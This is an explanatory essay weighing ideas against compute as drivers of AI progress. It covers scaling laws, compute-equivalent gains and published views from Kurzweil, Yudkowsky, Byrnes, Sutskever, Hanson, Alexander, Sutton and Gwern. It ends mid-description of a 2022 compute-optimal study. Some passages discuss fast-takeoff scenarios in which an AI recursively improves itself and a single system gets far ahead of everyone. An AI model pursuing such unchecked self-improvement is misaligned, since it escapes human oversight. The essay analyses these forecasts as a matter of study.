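# Does AI progress come from compounding insight or from scale? The claims and the evidence from scaling laws

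## What the claim says and what it measures

Modern artificial intelligence runs on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Since about 2010, developers have built ever larger networks and trained them on more data with more computing power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Over the same years, researchers also changed how they design networks, how they train them and what they train them on. Hardly anyone doubts that both kinds of change mattered, but people disagree about how much each contributed and whether new ideas work in a different way from added resources.

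One position in that dispute is that AI progress is exponential in insight but only linear in parameters and compute. The reasoning is that ideas build on one another, while a bigger machine only gives more of the same. "Exponential" and "linear" have exact meanings, so nobody can test the claim until someone defines a unit for insight.

### Parameters, data, compute and loss

Most of the evidence concerns language models, networks that learn to predict text. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute those probabilities from the text so far. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The training data is the text used in this process, and researchers measure it in tokens.

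Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating it. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Compute is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Because the parameter count is a factor in compute, "parameters and compute" are not independent resources.

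Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The penalty for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and the loss is the average penalty over text the model has not seen. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-ten chance would have a loss of 2.3, and raising that chance to one in four would lower the loss to 1.4. The loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. Researchers use the term "irreducible loss" for the part that no amount of scale removes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 1.9 in its experiments, which is about the loss of a model that always gives the right token a one-in-seven chance.

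Most people care more about whether a model can write working code or answer a medical question than about loss itself. They measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Loss and benchmark scores can follow different curves as compute grows, even for the same models.

### Why "linear" is the wrong word

The table shows four curves. Each starts at 10 when the resource stands at one unit.

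| Curve | Rule | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | each added unit adds 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Exponential | each added unit doubles the result | 10 | 20 | 80 | 1,280 | 327,680 |
| Logarithmic | each doubling of the resource adds 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Power law (falling) | each doubling of the resource multiplies the result by 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.1 |

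The first three curves have the same value at two units, so a single comparison between a small model and one twice its size could not distinguish them. By sixteen units, their values differ widely. The result in the last row is an error, so lower is better.

That last row uses a real figure from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95 if the model has enough data. They also found power laws for data and compute, though later fits have changed the numbers. They found that returns diminish when developers increase only the model size or only the amount of data.

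Benchmark scores often look more like the third row. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with invented figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

The slogan misstates the rival view, because a "merely linear" return to scale would be far better than what advocates of scale claim. With a linear return, sixteen times the compute would give sixteen times the ability, and no one who relies on scaling laws (the fitted formulas that link loss to resources) promises that.

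"Linear" could more charitably describe progress over time, though it would then not describe the effect of compute itself. If spending on training rises tenfold every few years, Amodei's imaginary score rises by 20 points in each such period, so its growth over time is linear until it nears 100%. This is true only because spending grows exponentially, and progress would slow as soon as that growth slowed.

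The choice of scale matters just as much. In a newsletter post on software progress, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, draws capability as a straight line against training compute. It suggests two measures of capability that might fit this picture: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, and the logarithm of a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then the horizon itself follows a power law in compute and grows exponentially while compute does. The same models would show steady progress over time on a chart of the logarithm and exponential progress on a chart of the horizon itself, so anyone who calls AI progress exponential should state the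 quantity and the scale.

### Three theses

With the curves sorted out, the slogan still runs together three claims about ideas:

- **Contribution:** ideas have contributed more than compute to past progress.
- **Compounding:** ideas arrive at a growing rate, because each one helps to find the next.
- **Leaps:** ideas produce jumps that scaling trends do not predict.

These claims are separate, but people tend to argue for one and conclude another. A field could find exactly one idea a year, each halving the compute needed for a given result, without any idea helping anyone find another. After ten years, it would need about a thousandth of the original compute. That improvement is exponential, and it may well exceed what bigger computers contributed. Efficiency gains multiply, so ideas found at a constant pace are enough to produce it. Evidence for compounding therefore has to show that the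 pace of discovery rises, and that it rises because of earlier ideas rather than because companies hired more researchers.

Small improvements can add up to a large contribution without any leaps. Amodei reports that every leading company regularly finds improvements, frequently small ones worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes medium ones worth about 2 times and occasionally one worth about 10 times. Four of the small ones together are worth slightly more than a doubling of compute, but outside observers would not see a jump. It is also possible that one design change could lift the field well above its trend, and that larger computers would then account for most of the progress over the following decade.

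Shah and colleagues hold one such mixed position. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so speed up their own improvement, which is a form of compounding. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to compute, data and research effort. These views are compatible because progress can accelerate sharply over calendar time while remaining smooth relative to research effort. The assumption also allows for surprises, as long as they are modest, rare and confined to narrow skills. Anyone who claims that AI advances in leaps therefore needs to specify the baseline for a leap and the input it is measured against.

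### One unit for ideas and compute

Researchers compare ideas with compute by expressing the effect of an idea as an amount of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose. To calculate it, researchers train a model by the old method with an amount of compute *C*, apply the new method at the same *C*, and record both scores. They then estimate the compute *C′* that the old method would need to match the new method's higher score. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

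On Amodei's invented curve, dollars can stand for operations if the price of compute stays fixed. The old method reaches 40% for $10 million and a new method does so for $5 million, so the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 2. If the developer spends the full $10 million on the new method, the score rises to about 46%, which the old method would have needed $20 million to reach. That $20 million is the effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain over a reference method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of reading such a gap, as less compute for the same capability ($5 million saved) or as more capability for the same compute (about six points gained).

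An idea with a gain of 2 moves a model as far along the same curve as doubling the hardware budget does. If insight means a stack of such gains, a score cannot be exponential in insight but linear in compute, which is a problem for the slogan. The two multipliers can still grow at different rates, so the contribution thesis can be measured by comparing their growth. If methods had improved tenfold while compute grew a thousandfold, ideas would have supplied one of the four tenfold steps. The actual figures are much less certain. The error bars on the yearly gains collected in Epoch AI's post run from 1.1 to 300.

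The arithmetic is also too simple because the gain from an idea can depend on how much compute the developer has. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute. Their main example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with model size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls a change compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at small scale but helps a great deal at larger scale.

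Once such changes exist, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with one refinement, a mixture-of-experts design that uses only part of the network for each token. The models differ only in training compute, which increases from each model to the next. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. One can therefore measure exponential "algorithmic progress" over a period in which nobody had a new idea, because an old idea yields larger gains with more compute.

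### What counts as an insight

A workable definition of an insight is a change of method that gives better performance from the same compute and data. Buying more chips or text does not qualify. A new architecture does, as does a better training method, such as a new rule for adjusting the parameters or a better split of the budget between model size and data. A data recipe, meaning a way of selecting, cleaning or rewriting text from the same raw supply, should also qualify, as should a better way of using a finished model.

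The accounts diverge on the last two. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to calling everything left over after compute "algorithmic progress", since he thinks most of it is better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this on small models by crossing public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At their largest scale, better designs gave a gain of a factor of 3.7 and better data a factor of 12. The gain from six years of insight is therefore 3.7 if "insight" excludes data recipes and about 15 if it includes them, based on the yearly rate of 1.57 that they measured for both together. They caution that much research on model design made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot measure.

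The definition of insight can even change whether hardware or ideas contributed more. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses nanochat, a recent small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. As a rough sanity check, he guesses that the reduction comes from a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering that fits the software to the machines, and 8 from better data. If only learning algorithms count as insight, hardware contributed slightly more, with a factor of 6 against 5. If engineering and data also count, ideas together contributed a factor of 100 against hardware's 6.

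Byrnes also warns of double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Clever programming then brings it back to 60%. If an analyst has already counted the new chips at 60%, counting the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain from ideas counts it twice.

Improvements made after a model's initial training raise a different problem, because their gains vary enormously with the test. Davidson and colleagues sort them into tools, prompts, programs that coordinate several copies of a model, methods for choosing among candidate answers, and extra training on specially prepared data. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions of fact, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as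 much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain above 3,900-fold on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Asking a model to reason step by step needed no further training and gave gains above 9-fold on many benchmarks, but each answer took about ten times as much compute to produce. This method uses "the same compute" only if one counts the compute for training the model and leaves out the compute for running it.

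Some ideas also become useful only after increases in scale. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the successful ones, has recently brought large improvements in mathematics and programming. Millidge attributes these improvements partly to data, because the method works only once the model can already solve some problems by itself, and better data had brought models to that point. According to Epoch AI's post, this kind of training would also plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. It is therefore not obvious how to divide the credit for these improvements among ideas, data and compute.

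## The case that ideas drive progress and build on one another

People who give ideas most of the credit for AI make different claims about them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest claim for compounding, which he applies to technology as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. He estimates that a paradigm shift, or major change of method, took a century or two around the year 1000 and takes only a few years now. He uses the rate of these shifts to measure overall technical progress, and estimates that this rate doubles about every ten years.

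In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) argues that progress accelerates because each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods, which the next stage uses to advance faster. He applies this to living things as well as machines. Evolution produced humans, who created technology and now use it to make better technology.

In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil converts a doubling of the rate of progress every decade into years of progress. He estimates that the twentieth century had as much change as about 25 years at its final pace, and that the twenty-first would have 20,000 years' worth. Counting each decade at its final rate roughly reproduces the larger figure. The first decade then supplies 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is nearer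 14,800. But nobody can measure "years of progress" directly, so the calculation only restates the doubling time he assumed.

His example is computing power. He regards Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as just one of the methods that have kept computing on an exponential path. His account is hard to use in an argument that sets ideas against compute, because he treats cheaper computing as one of the products of compounding ideas. He also sees a new method as continuing the old curve instead of jumping above it.

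Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expects progress to compound, mainly because an AI could use its gains to improve the system that does its thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that humans have lacked this ability. Inventions such as agriculture, science and computers made further inventions easier, but none let people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He asks how large the returns would be if an AI reinvested its gains this way.

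He illustrates it with *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If *k* is low, an AI that puts *w* units of work into its own design might gain only log *w*. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain raises it only to log 1,003, or 3.0013, so the process has already stalled. If *k* were slightly above 1, AI would gradually speed up economic growth. If it were far above 1, a single system could get far ahead of everyone else within a short time.

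Yudkowsky defends the last possibility, partly on evidence from human evolution. If each gain in ability required exponentially more effort, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it did not. He admits that this short version is greatly oversimplified. The argument also concerns natural selection, and the steps that are hard for engineers may be different. The compounding he describes becomes strong only once AI systems do the research, so the pace at which human researchers have found ideas so far is weak evidence for or against it.

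### How much hardware an idea can replace

Yudkowsky also holds a strong form of the contribution thesis. He thinks the computing power needed for human-level AI depends on how much its designers know, so there is no fixed threshold. In his debate with Hanson, which began on a blog in 2008, he roughly estimated that a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. He thought a superintelligent designer could build one that needed substantially less computing power. He therefore rejected forecasts, including Kurzweil's, that predict human-level AI will arrive when computers match the brain's processing power.

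Steven Byrnes, whose breakdown of the savings behind nanochat appeared above, makes a similar claim with more numbers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to come from a learning method that nobody has yet found. By AGI he means AI that can carry out ambitious projects without human help. He calls this method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks that language models lack it.

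Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors on the savannah needed. He attributes most of this ability to the cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million repeating units. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so if he is right, AI researchers have yet to discover at least one powerful learning method.

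He guesses that the new method could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one consumer graphics chip. Elsewhere he estimates that it would need a thousandth of the training compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from that period, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He thinks that once the method produced anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would bring it to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects this step to take at most about two years and does not rule out the possibility that it happens within a single training run.

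Byrnes expects the change to be sudden because of how he thinks a brain-like system would learn. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes very little more. He also expects a brain-like system to attract little notice until it does things that language models cannot, and by then it would be nearly finished.

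Byrnes therefore holds the thesis about leaps without relying on the other two. The jump he expects does not require AI to improve itself, although he thinks self-improvement could shorten it further. He also does not credit ideas with an unusually large share of progress in language models. In a note he added in July 2026, he calls the popular story of a long series of algorithmic improvements to language models somewhat misleading.

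One objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable method. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly when they could have come many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and he adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, remains unproven despite a $1 million prize. These cases show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but not how often that happens.

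A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* raises a more serious difficulty. Before anyone has the finished method, researchers will have cruder versions that need far more compute, and companies with large clusters will run them first, perhaps in combination with language models. The commenter expects some company to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide but still took years to develop, so a simple core does not guarantee quick development either. Even in Go, the commenter estimates, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

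Byrnes had answered part of this in advance. He argues that anyone who expects a smooth transition has to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. The bottleneck proposed in reply is efficiency, since it may take a long time to get from a system that needs a thousand times the compute of a human brain to one that needs no more than the brain does.

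The disagreement is about whether part of the method would be useful without the rest. Evolution keeps only changes that help, which suggests that it built the brain's method from parts that were each useful. But someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Nobody can resolve this without knowing the method. The argument that a partial version would be useful is stronger for methods that improve with scale, because companies already own the large clusters on which a crude version would first become useful.

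### Whether the field is short of ideas

Ilya Sutskever makes a more modest claim about the present. He co-wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI, and later co-founded OpenAI. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He said it is now an age of research again, "just with big computers".

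Sutskever's explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Once researchers knew that more compute, data and parameters reliably improved the result, companies had a low-risk way to spend money, and all of them took it. But the supply of text is finite, so this approach must eventually run out of data. Sutskever does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also thinks that models generalize far worse than people, who need much less practice to learn a skill well. People are good at mathematics and programming even though evolution had no time to prepare them for either, which suggests to him that humans have a better way of learning. He has ideas about what it might be but declined to discuss them.

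Sutskever thinks the bottleneck has moved from compute to ideas. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the computers to demonstrate them. Today, he says, there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 chips of 2017, equivalent by his estimate to about two of today's. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard design only because people tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Even a field that depends on ideas may therefore need a great deal of compute to tell the good ones from the bad.

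Sutskever also has a commercial stake in this view. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that OpenAI spends each year on experiments alone, according to public estimates cited by Patel. A few days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that current methods would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

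Sutskever's statements amount to a version of the contribution thesis in which ideas and scale take turns as the main constraint. They don't require exponential growth, and they are hard to reconcile with compounding. If each idea made the next one easier to find, a field with far more researchers than it had in 2012 should not be running short of ideas. Sutskever can reply that everyone was busy scaling. The shortage would then be a result of incentives, and it would still be unclear how productive the search for ideas could be.

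### A few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson, agreed that ideas build on one another. In Scott Alexander's summary of his view, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, every new technology gives inventors another starting point, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. They disagreed about the size of the steps. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, separated the AI of the time from a superhuman system. Hanson thought that useful tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He expected the sizes of insights to follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones.

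If a handful of insights is enough, one small team could find them and leave the rest of the world behind. If progress instead consists of thousands of small improvements, no team can make more than a fraction of them, and teams advance together by borrowing from one another.

A retrospective written about fifteen years after the debate began considered whether Hanson's or Yudkowsky's readers would have been more surprised by what followed. It gave Yudkowsky a clear win on Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand, which Hanson had thought promising and Yudkowsky had dismissed. It favored Hanson on whether AI systems would share what they learn. He had expected designs to converge as the field matured, and an improvement to the Transformer now helps with speech and images as well as text. It also sided with Hanson on compute, because anyone who had believed Yudkowsky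 would have been astonished by the years from 2012 to 2020, when the compute used in training runs doubled every six months and was nearly always important to improving results.

The author leaned towards Hanson on the number of insights but found both men's predictions vague. The main evidence was a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. The author thought it unclear who had been closer to right about how much AI would depend on accumulated human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But language models, which are much more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

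Several readers disputed these verdicts. One replied that the insight behind the Transformer was very simple and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in compute and the engineering needed to run it at that size. This weakens Altman's remark as evidence for many small insights, but it does not help Yudkowsky much, because it attributes the progress to scale. Another reader recalled that Hanson had expected AI to need separate engineering for each skill, in which case one network that writes, translates and programs should count against him.

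A third reader imagined sending back to 2008 either modern chips or recent research, including the Transformer paper. The reader guessed that researchers with the papers would have made a lot of progress on the machines they already had. That is doubtful, because the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grows with model size, so the paper would have been much less useful in 2008 than it is now. But the chips would also have been less useful to people who did not know what to run on them.

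Hanson's description of the process fits those fifteen years better than Yudkowsky's. Ideas spread quickly between groups, and none of them made compute unimportant. Yudkowsky's guess about the number of insights may still hold for a system that does not exist yet, and the method Byrnes thinks is missing would also belong to such a system.

### How long a new paradigm would take

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it is not necessarily far away. He lists the landmarks on the way to current systems as neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He asks how soon to expect another advance on the scale of the Transformer or deep learning.

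His estimate rests on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median estimate for the next advance of its size is nine more years. For an advance the size of deep learning, the median is sixteen. Under a common formula for the rule, after *a* years without such an advance, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This gives a 25% chance of an advance within *a*/3 years, which matches Alexander's figures of about three years for the Transformer and five for deep learning.

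He considers the objection that the easy discoveries come first, but replies that in practice growing fields attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. AI research has grown unusually fast and may soon have help from AI itself. He also doesn't expect a long delay between discovery and use, because most of the five years from the Transformer to ChatGPT went into building up scale that now exists. If language models stopped improving, he expects companies would spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and then "scaling will continue from wherever it left off".

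Alexander and Byrnes both expect a new paradigm to matter a great deal, but Alexander expects it to keep the trend going at the same rate, while Byrnes expects it to make AI jump far above the trend.

The formula also allows for long waits, which Alexander does not discuss. It gives a 25% chance that the wait exceeds 3*a* years, which is 27 years for an advance like the Transformer and 48 for one like deep learning. His own list contains such a wait. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, the formula would have predicted the next landmark in about 1985, but the next one on the list came in 2010. A forecaster who expected only a short interruption would have been wrong by 25 years. The case does not refute the formula, which gave about a one-in-five chance of a wait that long.

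The strongest reply is that one more advance might not be enough. Before Alexander's essay appeared, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that anyone who thinks language models will fall short has no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its central algorithm, if it has one. If language models showed some intelligence and then stalled, that would not prove that the field was one insight away from AGI. Lindy's Law can at best estimate the wait for another advance of a familiar size, not how many such advances AGI requires. If Sutskever is right that there are more companies than ideas, there may also be few untried proposals.

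Alexander's narrower point still holds. A one-in-four chance within three to five years is too high to ignore, even for someone who is sure that current methods will fail. But Lindy's Law alone is not enough to support his forecast that progress will pause briefly and then resume at the old rate.

### What would count as evidence

Histories of ideas tend to list more breakthroughs the closer they get to the time of writing. On Alexander's list, 43 years pass between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning, and the later gaps are seven, five and two years. The later entries are also narrower in scope, so the shorter gaps don't necessarily show the acceleration Kurzweil described. Modern deep learning is a way of building AI, while the entry for 2022 is a technique for turning a language model into a chatbot. People remember recent events in more detail, and it is not yet clear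 which of them will prove important.

An advocate of compounding therefore has to decide beforehand how large an idea must be to count, and then show that such ideas are arriving faster per researcher. Alexander's remark about growing fields suggests the opposite, because if a field needs more and more researchers to keep advances coming at the same rate, each advance takes more effort than the one before.

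The contribution thesis can be defended with another kind of hindsight. Some years after the debate, Yudkowsky attributed the heavy use of compute in recent AI to "cognitive limitations of the researchers", who might have managed with much less had they been cleverer. That explanation would fit any amount of compute, so it needs support from cases where a new method reaches a known level of performance with far less. This has happened on a modest scale. Byrnes roughly guesses that ideas, in the broad sense, cut the cost of matching GPT-2 about a hundredfold in seven years, which is still far from human-level intelligence on a 1996 desktop computer.

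Byrnes has made his own view easier to test by attaching numbers to it. If a system trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP ran a large project unaided, that would strongly support his view. He also predicted that language models will never found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human intervention, and a single success would prove him wrong. The lack of visible progress towards the new method is weak evidence either way, however, because he expects the method to look unimpressive until shortly before the jump and to arrive in 5 to 25 years.

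Sutskever has been less specific. When Patel asked what regularity might replace the power laws of pre-training, he did not name one. In 2013, Yudkowsky had suggested addressing this kind of vagueness by having each side write down its curve of returns and state which rival curves the historical record rules out.

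## The case that compute and data drive progress

People who credit compute and data have come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's request, because since 2020 they have published fitted curves that predict how much a model improves with scale. The view is older than the curves. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten all others by a large margin.

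His explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the best way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use much more of it eventually outperforms one that relies on that knowledge.

Sutton's cases come from four fields. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later, when programs combined search with a method of judging positions that they learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks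 replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

Winning these contests took ideas as well as more powerful computers. Somebody had to find search, self-play and statistical speech models, and Sutton grants that modern vision systems still have a few notions built in, including convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image. He distinguishes ideas that put human knowledge into a program from ideas that let the program acquire knowledge through search and learning. In terms of compute-equivalent gain, his claim is that the gain from hand-built knowledge shrinks as compute grows, while the gain from search and learning persists or increases. This could be true even if ideas have contributed a great deal to progress. Sutton also picks cases in which a general method won, and does not count the general methods that failed to improve with more compute.

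### The scaling hypothesis

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the writer known as Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which distinguishes two versions of the view. In the strong version, once researchers have one architecture that scales well, larger networks of that kind will develop increasingly sophisticated behavior by themselves. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind at the time, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, although each part will improve with scale. Both versions need ideas, but they differ on how many are still missing. Byrnes's view and Sutskever's recent position differ from the strong version on the same point. Sutskever once held something closer to the strong version. Gwern quotes him saying that the ideas behind deep learning "were all there" and that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction to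 combine them.

Gwern argues that learning to predict text might be enough to teach a model to reason. A program that guesses at random among all possible bytes needs 8 bits per character, and knowing which letters are common brings this down to about 5. Vocabulary and grammar reduce it further. Later improvements are much smaller but depend on harder skills. For example, a model that always matches pronouns to names correctly uses less than 0.02 fewer bits per character than one that guesses. People reach about 0.7 bits, so by this argument a model that predicts as well as they do must have learned whatever skills they use, including reasoning about causes and other people's intentions.

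For years Gwern found this argument logical but unconvincing, since the necessary text might not exist or the improvement might come too slowly to be affordable. GPT-3 was the evidence that changed Gwern's mind. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Gwern had expected the returns to diminish by about 100 billion parameters, but they continued roughly as forecast.

Gwern overstates the size of that step, however, in concluding that the loss halved from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. The first number uses base-2 logarithms, while the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3 and the fall is about a quarter. GPT-3 was still on the predicted curve, which mattered more for the scaling hypothesis.

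### What the 2020 scaling laws measured

That curve came from Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They trained Transformers on about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They varied the number of parameters, the amount of text and the length of training, as well as details such as the number of layers. They then fitted a power law to each resource in turn, making sure the others weren't limiting the model's performance.

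| Resource | Range | Exponent | Doubling multiplies loss by | Tenfold increase multiplies loss by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Data | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | 0.095 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Compute | about eight powers of ten | 0.050 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The scaling exponent determines the last two columns. Loss is proportional to 1/N^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, which gives the factor of 0.95 mentioned earlier. The full formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. The compute row assumes that the developer always chooses the best model size for the budget. Because these exponents are small, reducing the loss further takes a large increase in compute, which is the main concern of people who stress diminishing returns.

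The best evidence for scale in this work was that some design choices mattered little. At a fixed number of parameters, the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary 40-fold with only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of a network with 48 narrower layers.

These were all variations on the Transformer, though, and the choice of architecture can matter much more than the choice of shape within it. When Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs on the same text, the older networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but did worse on later ones. This result casts doubt, at least for long passages, on Gwern's suggestion that recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, would probably have worked too and that the Transformer was mostly a gain in efficiency.

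Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. They found that the best model size rises in proportion to C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about five times larger on less than twice as much text. In their results, model size grows faster than data even though data has the larger exponent in the table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token and needs fewer of them to reach a given loss.

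Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and so did Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens.

### Dividing a budget between model size and data

Two years later, a DeepMind team concluded that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split, the combination of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

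In one method, the team trained each of a set of model sizes for four different lengths of time. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a trend to the model sizes of those runs.

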